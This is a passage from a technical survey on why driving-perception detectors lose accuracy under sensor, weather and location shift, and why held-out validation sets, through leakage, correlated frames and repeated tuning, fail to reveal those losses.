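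The table extends this to three datasets, using the beam counts, vertical fields of view and points per beam listed in *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022). KITTI is an older dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, by day in clear weather. The last column assumes evenly spaced beams and a person 0.5 m wide, so it is only a rough guide.

| Dataset | Beams | Vertical field of view | Average gap between beams | Points per beam in one turn | Points on a pedestrian at 40 m |
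|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 64 | 20.0° | 0.32° | 2,258 | about 35 |
| KITTI | 64 | 26.8° | 0.43° | 1,863 | about 21 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 40.0° | 1.29° | 1,084 | about 4 |

The number of beams alone describes a LiDAR poorly, because beam density also depends on the vertical angle the beams cover. Wei and colleagues calculate that the 32 beams of nuScenes, spread over 40 degrees, are only as dense as 16 beams spread over Waymo's 20 degrees.

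Developers often compensate for sparse scans by merging several of them. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of feeding a network the last five nuScenes scans, which cover 250 milliseconds. Merging gives more points on a parked car, but a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves almost 40 cm in that time, so their points are smeared in the merged scan.

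### Fewer beams and other scan patterns

Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of point density by deleting beams from KITTI's validation scans, leaving the streets, cars and labels unchanged. They trained PointPillars, a fast detector that divides the scene into vertical columns, on the full 64 beams. At KITTI's "moderate" difficulty, with a required overlap of 0.7, its average precision for cars was 65.9 with 32 beams, 47.5 with 16, and 38.8 with 16 beams and half the points in each.

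Deleting beams removes information and makes the input unfamiliar to the detector. Training a detector for the sparser input helps separate these effects. Wei and colleagues trained one on 16-beam data, with guidance from a network that had seen denser scans, and it scored 59.9, compared with 47.5 without this training. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for at least 12 of the points lost at 16 beams. At 32 beams, the same comparison gives only 4 points.

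The effect of a change in the point cloud also depends on the network's architecture. Sanchez and colleagues trained six segmentation networks on SemanticKITTI, a version of the KITTI recordings with a class label on every point, and deleted every second beam from the test scans. Five networks lost between 4.6 and 7.6 points of mIoU, while the sixth, CENet, lost 19.7. CENet lays the scan out as an image in which height corresponds to vertical angle, so removing beams changes the spacing of everything in that image.

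A different scan pattern can lower a network's score more than missing beams do. PandaSet contains the same drives recorded by a spinning 64-beam LiDAR and by a solid-state LiDAR, which doesn't spin and covers only 60 degrees in front of the car. All six networks scored 35% to 65% lower on the solid-state scans than on the spinning LiDAR's scans. The score of SRUNet, which groups points into small cubes, fell from 44.2 to 22.2. Some of the drops may come from distance, because the solid-state sensor reaches 150 m and Sanchez and colleagues put the range of the training scans at about 50 m.

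Rist and colleagues provide indirect evidence that networks learn the scan pattern along with the scene. They left the input scans unchanged but trained the network to label points gathered from many scans and to recognise the empty space between them, so the labels no longer followed the rings that a single scan leaves on the road. This improved transfer between nuScenes and Waymo by 7–8% over ordinary training but slightly worsened transfer to and from KITTI. Dependence on the scan pattern is therefore a plausible cause of the losses between nuScenes and Waymo, but another cause seems to matter more for KITTI.

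Recording one place with several LiDARs at once makes it possible to compare the sensors without also comparing different streets. *LightLoc++* (2026), a study of how vehicles determine their position, shows clear differences in point density, field of view and sampling pattern between three LiDARs recorded at the same location.

### Mounting height and position

A LiDAR beam tilted 2 degrees downwards meets the road about 52 m away if the sensor is on a roof 1.8 m above the road, and about 17 m away if it is on a bumper 0.6 m up. Software can correct the coordinates for the difference in height, but it can't supply the missing points for people whom a parked car hides from the lower sensor.

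The number of sensors may also change. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) contrasts nuScenes, which uses a single roof LiDAR, with commercial buses, which often carry LiDARs at their corners because the body of the bus would block the view from one sensor. The two arrangements produce different point clouds even in the same region.

*GBlobs* (2025) describes a track on this problem in the RoboSense Challenge 2025. Entrants trained detectors on simulated scans from four known sensor placements, and the organisers tested the detectors on undisclosed placements. As with the simulated camera placements above, the drop in performance on real vehicles could be larger or smaller.

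### Return strength

Return strength helps a network distinguish materials, such as lane paint and asphalt, but the recorded value also depends on the sensor's calibration. Hahner and colleagues note that the Velodyne HDL-64E, the LiDAR used for KITTI, adjusts its gain by an undisclosed internal method so that its readings always span 0 to 255. The same road marking can therefore produce different readings in different surroundings. Sanchez and colleagues point out that a firmware update can also change the readings.

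Sanchez and colleagues compared their six networks with and without return strength as an input. Including it raised every network's score by 1.5 to 6.2 points on SemanticKITTI, the dataset they were trained on, but lowered every score by 0.1 to 8.5 points on SemanticPOSS, which was recorded on a Chinese university campus. The scores fell even though the values had been rescaled to make the two sensors more alike. For some networks, the comparison was between a published model and a retrained one, so training differences may contribute. For KPConv, they trained both versions, and return strength raised the score by 1.6 points on SemanticKITTI and lowered it by 6.0 on SemanticPOSS. A developer who chose inputs by validation score would keep return strength and get a worse system for the new site.

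Wavelength also affects return strength. Hahner and colleagues give typical wavelengths of 850 nm and 903–905 nm, while some newer LiDARs use 1,550 nm. The share of light that cloth and paint reflect varies with wavelength, and water absorbs far more at 1,550 nm. A wet coat may therefore produce returns of different strength in two LiDARs that use different wavelengths, even when their beams follow identical paths.

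### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

In 2020, an influential experiment traced much of the loss between datasets to the size of the cars. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained a detector called PointRCNN on each of five datasets and tested it on all five. Trained on KITTI, it scored 12.3 on Waymo, where the Waymo-trained version scored 67.9. In the other direction, the Waymo-trained detector scored 13.2 on KITTI against 68.9 for the KITTI-trained one. (These are again average precisions for moderately difficult cars at an overlap of 0.7.)

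The detectors had found most of the cars but had drawn boxes of the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap below 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the one trained on KITTI. When they kept each detected car's position and heading but corrected the size of its box, the score rose from 12.3 to 63.0 on Waymo and from 13.2 to 60.6 on KITTI.

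An invented example shows why errors in box size lower scores so much under a strict overlap test. A car is 4.0 m long, 1.7 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the detector predicts a perfectly centred box of 4.8 × 2.0 × 1.8 m. The car fills 10.2 of the box's 17.3 cubic metres, an overlap of 0.59, so the detection counts as a failure. Seen from above, the car fills 6.8 of 9.6 square metres, an overlap of 0.71, and the detection passes. This is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, who found a much smaller drop when overlap was measured from above, with the KITTI-trained detector scoring 43.9 on Waymo.

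A score of 12.3 therefore doesn't mean that the vehicle would miss seven cars in eight. Size errors still matter on the road, because a planner that underestimates a car's length may steer too close behind it or cut in too early in front of it.

Size shift also does not fully fit the definition of covariate shift, because P(Y|X) can change. A LiDAR usually captures only the near sides of a car, and the network infers the rest from patterns in its training data. If the visible points are too few to identify the car model, the same points can come from a 4 m hatchback in Karlsruhe or a 5 m pickup in Phoenix, so the most likely box depends on the country.

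Car size, which Wang and colleagues called the primary hurdle, is not the main one for every pair of datasets. For a detector moved from Waymo to nuScenes, which also contains American roads, Wei and colleagues report a score of 17.2 without correction and 18.6 with Wang and colleagues' size correction. Wei and colleagues raised the score to 22.9 by matching the point density and using their own training method.

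A detector can score higher on a new dataset than on the one it was trained on if the new scans are denser. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the detector trained on nuScenes scored 21.2 on nuScenes and 30.8 on Waymo, where cars are easier to detect because each has about ten times as many points.

### Fog

Fog weakens a LiDAR's light on the way out and again on the way back, so it reduces the returned power by a factor of e^(−2βd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the object. At β = 0.02 per metre (a visibility of about 150 m), 13.5% of the return remains at 50 m and 1.8% at 100 m. The contrast in a camera image falls less, to 37% and 14% at the same distances, because it depends only on the trip from object to camera.

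The loss from fog comes on top of the fall with distance squared. Suppose a LiDAR can just detect a dark coat at distance D in clear air. In fog, the same coat gives an equally strong return at the distance d that satisfies

$$d\,e^{\beta d}=D$$

In fog with β = 0.02, a sensor with a clear-air range of D = 100 m has a range d of about 43 m. A sensor with D = 200 m reaches about 60 m, so doubling the clear-air range adds only 17 m in this fog.

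Fog also creates false points, because droplets scatter some of the pulse back to the sensor, most strongly within a few metres of it. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), which uses Hahner and colleagues' model, explains that an object's point keeps its position but loses intensity if the object's weakened echo is still stronger than the fog's. If the fog's echo is stronger, the sensor reports a false point close to the car instead of the object's point.

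Fog adds false points unevenly. Hahner and colleagues show a foggy road with a hill on one side and open country on the other, where the false points appear only on the open side. The nearby hill returns a stronger echo than the fog, while a pulse sent into open space hits little besides the fog. Reporting the last echo instead of the strongest reduces the false points but does not remove them all. An attacker can also create false returns by other means.

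Hahner and colleagues measured the effect on detection in real fog, using the Seeing Through Fog dataset. They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes and tested them on scenes from the same dataset. They scored the detection of moderately difficult cars, with a required overlap of 0.5.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 |
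| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 |

Detectors scored 5 to 8 points lower in light fog than in clear weather, and 31 to 39 points lower in dense fog. The foggy and clear scenes show different traffic, so these drops are not due to fog alone, but they are large and similar across detectors. Adding simulated fog to the training data recovered only 1 to 5 points in dense fog. Either the simulation omits something important about real fog, or most of the loss comes from returns that never reach the sensor. Based on the power equation, missing returns are probably a large part of it. The dense-fog test contains 1,186 cars and 490 pedestrians but only 28 cyclists, too few to draw conclusions about them.

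### Snow on the air and snow on the cars

Falling snow scatters light and adds false points to LiDAR scans. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) took five detectors trained on clear KITTI scans and tested them on WADS-3D, a set of winter recordings from northern Michigan with 30,104 labelled cars. In the heaviest snowfall, snowflakes made up 28% of the points. All five detectors scored higher as the number of snow points rose, although one would expect heavier snowfall to worsen detection.

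Yang and Bos then filtered out the snow points, and the average score rose by 6.7%. This indicates that snowflakes do harm detection, but even after filtering, scores still increased with snowfall. The cars in heavier snow were no closer, but they returned more points (the correlation with snowfall was 0.82 across the groups of scans). A second dataset, recorded in Canada with a 32-beam LiDAR, showed the same upward trend, although filtering did not improve scores there.

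Yang and Bos attribute the result to snow settling on the cars. The snow makes the cars larger and covers their shiny paint, which reflects a slanting pulse away from the sensor, with a rough white surface that scatters light in all directions. Their separate comparison of clean and snow-covered cars with four LiDARs supports this explanation. The evidence from the road is a correlation, though, and the heavy-snow scans may also differ in the streets and cars they show. The result covers only cars. A walking pedestrian collects much less snow than a parked car, and Yang and Bos leave pedestrians to future work.

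Sun and colleagues reported drops of up to 50% in vehicle detection under heavy snow. However, their study combined four datasets with different LiDARs, so its result does not separate the effect of snow from the effect of changing sensors.

### Wet roads and spray

A wet road partly reflects a slanting LiDAR pulse forwards instead of scattering it back to the sensor, so patches of road can be missing from the scan. The reflected beam can also hit a car, which places a false copy of the car below the road surface.

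Spray is harder to study. Tyres throw up droplets that reflect the laser and trail behind the vehicle, so a detector may extend the box around a lorry or report a second vehicle behind it. *Robo3D*, the benchmark discussed next, simulates fog, snow and wet ground but not spray. Hahner and colleagues mention that exhaust smoke causes noise similar to fog.

### Simulated weather and sensor faults

*Robo3D* (2023) adds artificial damage to existing scans, which keeps the streets and labels fixed. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) used Robo3D to test networks trained on clean scans. They tested seven on damaged nuScenes scans and nine on damaged SemanticKITTI scans. The table gives the loss in mIoU points, from the least to the most affected network.

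| Simulated change | Loss on nuScenes | Loss on SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4–20 | 8–26 |
| Wet ground | 0–3 | 5–11 |
| Snow | 9–33 | 8–19 |
| Motion blur | 0–42 | 8–37 |
| Missing beams | 5–23 | 5–9 |
| Crosstalk (stray pulses from other lasers) | 9–47 | 6–43 |
| Incomplete echoes | 10–21 | 7–15 |
| Different sensor | 23–49 | 8–19 |

The simulated change of sensor lowered every network's score on nuScenes by more than 20 points, while wet ground lowered scores by at most 3. The same fault can affect networks very differently. The effect also varies by dataset. MinkowskiNet, which groups LiDAR points into small cubes, scored 47 points lower with crosstalk on nuScenes but only 6 lower on SemanticKITTI. Motion blur barely changed its score on nuScenes but lowered it by 31 points on SemanticKITTI. A robustness result from one LiDAR is therefore weak evidence of how the same architecture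 will perform with another.

The figures for fog and snow are also limited by the simulation. *Robo3D* generates its fog with Hahner and colleagues' method, which assumes that fog is uniform. Its simulated snow degrades every network, which the real snow that Yang and Bos studied did not. Yang and Bos say that such simulations generally model the flakes in the air but leave out the snow on the cars.

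### The mix of scenes

A network can score lower in a new place even when the vehicle carries the same model of LiDAR. Abou Haidar and colleagues took seven networks trained on nuScenes and tested them on ParisLuco3D, which was recorded in Paris with the same Velodyne HDL-32E. MinkowskiNet had the best Paris score of the seven, 32.5, compared with 73.5 on nuScenes.

In Paris, MinkowskiNet scored 78.1 for cars and 51.7 for pedestrians, but every network scored 0.0 for trailers and under 2 for traffic cones. Such rare classes pull down the mean. Some of the Paris recordings include rain, umbrellas and standing water, so appearance shift also contributes to the loss, and differences in labelling may add to it.

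They also trained on SemanticKITTI, so the sensor changed from 64 beams in training to 32 in testing. MinkowskiNet scored 33.3 in Paris, about the same as before. CENet scored 2.9, compared with 31.6 when trained on nuScenes. The two training sets use different classes, which could explain a small difference but not a tenfold drop. A likely cause is CENet's image-like layout of the scan, which was also the most affected when Sanchez and colleagues deleted beams.

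The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a car at 80 m has about a quarter of the points it would have at 40 m. A vehicle that moves from town to motorway must detect traffic further ahead, so the objects it needs to detect have fewer points even though the sensor hasn't changed.

### Conditions that affect cameras and LiDAR together

The table compares LiDAR and the camera under the conditions covered so far. It draws on the simulation rules in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), which disturb both sensors in fog, rain, snow and glare but only the camera at night. These rules are design choices rather than measurements, though the physics described above supports them.

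| Condition | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Noise, blur, dark objects | Little effect |
| Low sun | Saturated patches | A few noisy points |
| Fog | Less contrast with distance | Weak or missing returns, false points nearby |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide objects | False points, hidden objects |
| Snow lying on cars and roads | Surfaces look alike | May increase the returns from cars |
| Wet road | Reflections of lights | Missing road points, mirrored objects |
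| Spray | Hides vehicles | False points that follow a vehicle |
| Dirt or water on a sensor's window | Blocks part of that camera's view | Blocks part of that LiDAR's view |
| New exposure or image processing | Altered pixels | No effect |
| New beam layout or return-strength scale | No effect | Altered points |
| Larger cars | Unfamiliar size and shape | Unfamiliar size and shape |

Dirt can affect a single sensor by landing on its window, or several at once when a passing lorry sprays the whole car. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) cites a study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that dirt, raindrops and fog in camera images significantly degraded perception and that adding LiDAR and radar helped.

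Combining sensors therefore protects against some conditions much better than others. Suppose that at night a camera detector misses 40% of pedestrians and a LiDAR detector misses 5%. Together they miss at most 5%. Now suppose that each detector misses 30% in fog. If the misses were independent, together they would miss 9%. But fog hides distant pedestrians from both sensors, so the detectors tend to miss the same people, and together they could miss as many as 30%. An evaluator can't work out where in that range the vehicle falls from the separate miss rates, and so has to count the pedestrians that both detectors missed.

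## Why a held-out validation set misses the shift

Researchers found most of the losses in the last two sections by testing a detector on data from outside its training collection. The detector's own validation set would not have shown them, for two reasons. The first is mathematical and applies to any held-out set, however carefully engineers build it. The second is that the way engineers record and divide driving data can make the score too high even for the places the collection covers.

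### What the score estimates

For a loss that averages over examples, such as the miss rate, the validation score is

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

If the n validation examples are independent draws from the training distribution, and nobody used them to choose the model f, the validation score is an unbiased estimate of R_train(f), the risk under that distribution, and its random error shrinks as n grows. More examples from the training distribution make this estimate more precise, but they don't correct for any difference between R_train(f) and the risk on the road.

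The score also can't depend on inputs outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Two detectors could behave identically in clear air, while in fog one finds every pedestrian and the other finds none. If the collected data contains no fog, both detectors get the same score on every validation set drawn from it. Reweighting the validation examples to resemble the road doesn't help, because there are no foggy examples to weight.

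A validation set can miss a rare condition almost as easily as an absent one. In the earlier fog example, 1% of pedestrians in the validation data appear in fog, compared with 20% on the road. The table adds two hypothetical replacements for the detector in that example.

| Detector | Misses in clear air | Misses in fog | Validation miss rate | Road miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 30% | 2.28% | 7.6% |
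| Twice as bad in fog | 2% | 60% | 2.58% | 13.6% |
| Twice as bad in fog, slightly better in clear air | 1.5% | 60% | 2.09% | 13.2% |

Doubling the fog miss rate raises the overall miss rate on validation by 0.3 points. That is about the 95% margin of error for 10,000 independent pedestrians, so a developer could take it for noise. The same change raises the miss rate on the road by 6 points. The detector in the last row is a worse problem because it beats the original on validation, so a developer would switch to it even though it misses far more people on the road.

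A separate score for fog would show that both replacements do worse there than the original, since they miss about 60 of the 100 pedestrians in fog and the original misses about 30. But someone has to label the foggy images and decide to score them separately, and the validation set has to contain enough of them. BDD100K's validation set has only 12, which is too few.

### The Ben-David bound

Learning theory offers a way to relate the two risks. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved upper limits on the deployment risk of a binary classifier, one that answers yes or no. Their first theorem, in the notation used so far, is

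$$R_{\text{deploy}}(h)\le R_{\text{train}}(h)+d_1+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{deploy}}|,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{deploy}}|\big\}$$

Here h is the classifier, and f_train and f_deploy are the correct labelling rules in the two settings. The last term measures how often these rules disagree, so under covariate shift it is zero. The middle term is the variation divergence between the two input distributions:

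$$d_1=2\,\sup_{B}\big|P_{\text{train}}(B)-P_{\text{deploy}}(B)\big|$$

B ranges over all sets of inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between a set's probabilities under the two distributions. In the fog example, the set with the largest difference is "foggy inputs", which has a probability of 1% in one distribution and 20% in the other, so d₁ is 0.38. The theorem then guarantees a road miss rate of at most 2.28% + 38%, or about 40%. The true rate is 7.6%, so the bound is correct but too loose to help anyone decide whether to release the detector.

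In practice nobody knows d₁ either. Ben-David and colleagues cite proofs that it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. No two camera images are identical, so B could consist of exactly the road images in the sample. B would then contain the whole road sample and none of the training sample, and the estimated divergence would be 2, the maximum, even if both samples came from the same distribution. The divergence also includes differences that no reasonable classifier would react to.

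Their second theorem therefore counts only the differences that could matter to classifiers from a chosen class H, such as all networks of a given design. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{deploy}}(h)\le R_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

| Term | What it measures | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| R_train(h) | Risk under the training distribution | Leakage and repeated tuning distort the validation score that estimates it |
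| ½ d̂ | How much more often two classifiers in H could disagree on one set of images than on the other | Needs the best possible classifier for telling the two sets apart |
| Square root | Sampling error with m′ unlabelled images from each distribution; d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex H is | Enormous for large networks |
| λ | Combined risk, over both distributions, of the single best classifier in H | Needs labels from the road |

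An engineer can estimate the divergence term without annotated road images by training a classifier to distinguish training images, marked 0, from road images, marked 1. If the classifier separates them easily, the divergence is large. The guarantee assumes that this classifier is the best in its class, but finding the best one is computationally intractable for most classes of classifiers. A weaker classifier misses some differences and so underestimates the divergence, which means the limit is no longer guaranteed to hold.

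The square-root term is a bigger problem. Suppose d is 1 million, which is modest for a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, and there are a million unlabelled images from each distribution. The term is then about 21, or 2,100 percentage points, even though risk cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the term to 10 percentage points would take more than 80 billion images.

The most basic obstacle is λ. If no classifier in H does well on both clear and foggy images, λ is large and training on clear images can't produce a good foggy-weather classifier. Measuring λ requires labelled road data, and a developer who has that data can measure the road risk directly. According to the theorem, whether a validation score transfers depends on the inputs differing little, as the classifier processes them, and on one model working well in both places. The theorem doesn't give a figure for a real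 vehicle, and a high upper limit on error isn't evidence that performance will drop.

### Frames from the same video

The argument so far applies even if the validation set is a fair sample of the training distribution. Leakage, which is information shared between training and evaluation data, is a further problem because it makes the sample unfair and inflates the score.

Randomly splitting video frames is the most obvious way to produce a validation set that misses the shift. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten practitioners at one carmaker. One machine-learning engineer described pooling images from several vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation. Under such a split, the frames directly before and after a validation frame both go to validation only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The other 91%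 of validation frames have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. At 12 images a second, a car moving at 36 km/h travels less than a metre between frames, so adjacent frames show the same pedestrian from almost the same position.

A network can score well on such a frame by memorising the neighbour. Evidence that networks do this comes from general image collections, not driving data. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, compared images from the training and evaluation parts of seven popular datasets, using the numerical summary that a pretrained network called CLIP gives each image. Every dataset had some overlap. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of an evaluation set and near-identical ones up to 7%, with a highest total of 10%. Both kinds affected test results, and usually raised them. (Where the two copies had different labels, scores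 sometimes fell.)

These percentages are probably too low. Ramos and colleagues set a strict similarity threshold to avoid false alarms, and in their trial it caught only 16% of images that they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered. Consecutive video frames also differ in viewpoint, so finding no matches with a strict similarity check is only weak evidence that the split is clean.

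### The same streets in both sets

Public driving datasets generally avoid the mistake of splitting frames at random by keeping each recorded sequence on one side of the split. But training and evaluation sequences can still come from the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2024) measured the distance from each evaluation sample in two datasets to the nearest training sample. In nuScenes, 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples were within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%. The nuScenes cars covered only about 5 km² in total, so they kept returning to the same roads.

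Geographic overlap between the training and validation sets matters most for online mapping, where a network maps the road from current sensor data, without a stored map. Road markings stay in place between visits, so a network that recognises a building or a traffic sign can reproduce the markings it memorised there in training instead of detecting them.

To find out how much of the reported performance came from this, Lilja and colleagues re-split each dataset by location. They drew the regions by hand so that the training, validation and test sets (70%, 15% and 15%) had a similar mix of neighbourhoods, and for nuScenes they checked that weather and time of day were also balanced. The share of evaluation samples within 5 m of a training sample fell to about 1% in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2. They also tried a harder split that held out whole cities in Argoverse 2 and whole districts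 of Singapore in nuScenes, and averaged the results over two or three such splits.

The table gives the mapping mAP for each method. This mAP is based on matching predicted lines to true lines at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, so it isn't comparable with the mAP for object detection. The first two columns of scores are for the test sets.

| Dataset | Method | Original split | New areas, same cities | New cities or districts |
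|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | VectorMapNet | 54.8 | 18.2 | 8.7 |
| nuScenes | MapTR, small image network | 42.4 | 11.1 | – |
| nuScenes | MapTR | 59.9 | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| nuScenes | MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| nuScenes | MapTRv2 with LiDAR | 65.8 | 20.1 | – |
| nuScenes | StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| Argoverse 2 | VectorMapNet | 42.0 | 32.9 | 24.0 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTR | 62.1 | 48.2 | 41.8 |
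| Argoverse 2 | MapTRv2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTRv2, map in 3D | 62.1 | 52.6 | – |
| Argoverse 2 | StreamMapNet | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

On nuScenes, the methods that draw map lines lost between 31 and 47 points when tested in new areas, and three of them lost more than 45. On Argoverse 2, the losses were 8 to 14 points. Methods that label cells in a map grid also scored lower in new areas. The best of these on nuScenes fell from 44.2 to 24.2 on a different measure, the overlap between predicted and true cells.

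Another of Lilja and colleagues' experiments makes memorisation a much better explanation for the lower score than the possibility that the new split has harder test roads. They retrained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, with about the same number of training steps. Its validation score rose from 61.5 to 86.4 on the original split, but only from 26.7 to 27.2 on the split by location. The extra frames therefore helped almost exclusively on streets that the network had seen in training. Adding new places did more for unseen streets. Moving the validation areas into training added about a fifth more samples and raised the test score for new areas from 26.2 to 28.7.

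The networks' predictions are consistent with this. A network trained on the original split correctly placed a road edge that no camera could see, and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers on the opposite carriageway. Lilja and colleagues caution that in some such cases a network might infer a hidden line from the width of the road.

Design choices that helped on the original, leaky split helped less on the new, clean one. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task raised its nuScenes validation score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original split, but only from 25.3 to 25.9 on the new one. A developer relying on the original split would have spent effort on a component that adds little in new places.

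Revisited streets should affect object detection less, because the cars and pedestrians have usually changed by the next visit. Lilja and colleagues consider the original splits fair for detection, the task they were made for. But the background can still help a detector, and they cite 2021 work in which Andrea Simonelli and colleagues also observed geographic overlap in 3D object detection. The 45-point losses are therefore a warning about the splitting method, not an estimate of how much a pedestrian detector loses in a new city.

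### Shared vehicles, seasons and selection rules

Splitting a dataset by location doesn't vary anything else about how the data was collected. Both sides of the new nuScenes split still come from the same two cars with the same sensors, so the validation score can't show a loss like the one Embacher and colleagues measured when they changed the camera positions.

If a company records only from April to September, its validation set will contain no snow and little low winter sun, however engineers split the data. The rules for choosing what to label can also leave gaps, which are easier to overlook. Suppose staff discard blurred frames, or drives during which a sensor failed, before annotation. The detector is then neither trained nor validated on such inputs, but it will still receive them on the road.

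A network may even learn to rely on traces of how its data was collected. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports an extreme case in a language model tested on a widely used collection of true and fake news. The model had learned to favor signs of where an article came from over signs of whether it was true. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.9999 on validation articles that shared the training topics, but on articles about other topics it averaged 0.26 over five training runs.

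Some of that collapse came from the decision threshold. The best possible threshold for the new topics would have given an F1 of 0.80, so the model still ranked articles fairly well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A driving detector also has a threshold, which developers usually set on validation data. If fog lowers the confidence values for pedestrians, a threshold that suited clear days will reject some pedestrians that the network had picked out.

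### How many independent samples a validation set holds

Validation sets for driving look large because cameras produce many frames. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames, but they come from 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. Frames within a scene share the street, the light, the weather and most of the road users, so a detector that fails on one is likely to fail on the next.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If every scene has m frames and the errors on any two frames in a scene have correlation ρ, then n frames carry the information of

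$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With n = 6,000, m = 40 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the denominator is 20.5 and the result is about 290. The true correlation depends on the detector and the error. A ρ of 0.1 would give about 1,220 frames, and 0.9 about 170.

Correlation between frames widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the score. At an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin would be 0.8 percentage points if all 6,000 frames were independent, but it is 3.5 points when they are equivalent to only 290 independent frames. A developer who calculates the margin from the frame count would treat a 2-point improvement as reliable when it could easily be due to chance. The margin is even wider for rare conditions. If night makes up 11.6% of the validation frames, as it does of nuScenes overall, there are about 17 night scenes, equivalent to about 34 independent frames.

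Recording at a higher frame rate barely helps, because as m grows, the effective number approaches the number of scenes divided by ρ, which is 300 here. Adding scenes helps only to the extent that they differ from one another. Lilja and colleagues found that Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes, but that its samples fell into only 1.7 times as many squares when they laid a grid of 60 m squares over both datasets. One square contained 1,398 samples.

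### Repeated tuning on one set

Developers use the validation set to choose between models, and each choice fits the final system a little more closely to that set. Suppose 20 detectors all have a true error rate of 10%, and a developer keeps the one with the best validation score. With 290 effective frames, each measured error rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the lowest of 20 independent measurements is on average 1.9 standard errors below the true rate. The chosen detector would appear to have an error rate of about 6.7%, though it is no better than the others. Real detectors tend to fail on the same frames, which reduces the effect. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best score understates the true error rate by about 1.5 points on average.

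New frames from the same collection would correct this kind of error, but they would not reveal choices that suit only that collection's conditions, such as keeping LiDAR return strength as an input.

### What ten practitioners reported

Babu and colleagues interviewed two system designers, two verification engineers, and six people who build datasets and models. They mostly agreed that leakage means having the same or very similar data in training and evaluation. All six builders had encountered it, in industry or in academic and personal projects, and most blamed the way the data was split. One verification engineer said constant re-splitting was a cause, because each new split moves old evaluation data into training until no clean test set is left. Another participant had deliberately leaked data in a pilot study that was short of data, and the team never released that model.

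The engineers usually became suspicious when a score seemed too good, for instance on a kind of scene with few training examples. Some also compared images with CLIP or grouped them by GPS position. These checks catch different things. For example, one engineer found recordings of the same place driven in opposite directions and considered their content the same, although the pictures differ. An image comparison would probably treat them as unrelated, while a GPS check would flag them.

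The participants who had encountered leakage in industry said they caught it in feasibility studies or pilots, well before production. However, they could report only the leaks they noticed, and a modest inflation of the score is easy to miss. The designers and verification engineers, who might be expected to provide an independent check, mainly considered whether the test data covered all scenarios. A test set can cover every scenario and still include the same streets as the training set. Ten interviews at one company can't establish how common these problems are in the industry, but they do show that experienced engineers at a carmaker have made the random-split mistake.

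### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even without leakage, a validation set may not distinguish a model that will transfer from one that won't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A task is underspecified when many models fit the training distribution equally well. Data from that distribution then provide no basis for choosing among the models, although the models may behave differently on other distributions.

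In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to recognise tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy on images from the new one ranged from about 50% (chance level for this task) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs for each model did not remove the spread.

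The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, so the shift is more like a change of camera than a change of city. Miller and colleagues suspected that similar images from the same slide contributed to the spread in results. In a separate experiment on small photographs, they filled a dataset with altered copies of a few originals. This increased the spread much more when they did it to the test set than to the training set. Some of the models' apparent unpredictability may therefore come from test sets with too few independent examples, a problem that driving data usually shares.

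### When a better score does mean a better system

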